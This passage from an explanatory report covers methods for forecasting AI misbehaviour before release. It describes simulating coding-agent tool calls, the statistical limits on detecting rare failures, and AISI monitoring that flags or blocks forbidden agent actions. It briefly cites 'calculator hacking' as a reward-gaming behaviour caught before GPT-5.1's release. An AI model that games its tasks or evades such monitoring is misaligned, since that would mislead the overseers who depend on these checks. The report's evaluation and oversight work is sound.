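### Simulating agents that use tools

The main study leaves out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), OpenAI's enterprise customers, and developers who connect to its models through their own software. Agents are much harder to simulate than chats. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and websites at that moment. Recreating those conditions may be infeasible, but letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. This problem arose in AISI's July tests.

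Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. To make the results more realistic, they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated records and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had it, about the same as guessing. This shows that the records look realistic to a language model, but not that an agent would cause harm as often in the simulation as in reality, although rates from repeating GPT-5.4's own work were similar to the real ones.

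### Failures too rare for the sample

Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 real replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour that should appear 20 times on average will appear fewer than ten times about 0.5% of the time. The lowest rate they could reliably detect was therefore

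20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%,

or one reply in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The main support for the assumption about the audit is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and that was a fairly common behaviour.

Catastrophes may be far rarer than one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including the failure at all, while a service that handles 100 million would have about ten failures. Detecting the failure by the same standard as above would take about 200 million conversations.

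Eshra and colleagues cite this loss of resolution as a reason to reach rare events in stages. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, but warn that it would still fail if a new model can do things that the old conversations give it no chance to do. AISI reaches a similar conclusion about its simulations, and says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent open question.

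Outside evaluators have less data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 conversations rules out only rates above 3 per 100,000, and some of the behaviours had real rates close to that.

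None of these figures describes training, and none comes with a rate that would stop a release. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts can inform release decisions, but they don't set a limit. AISI is restricting internet access in its own tests, checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and adding monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen, but these safeguards don't set a numerical limit either. If AISI also records every run and every block, the monitoring will provide the data on attempts and exposure that most of the 2026 disclosures lack.
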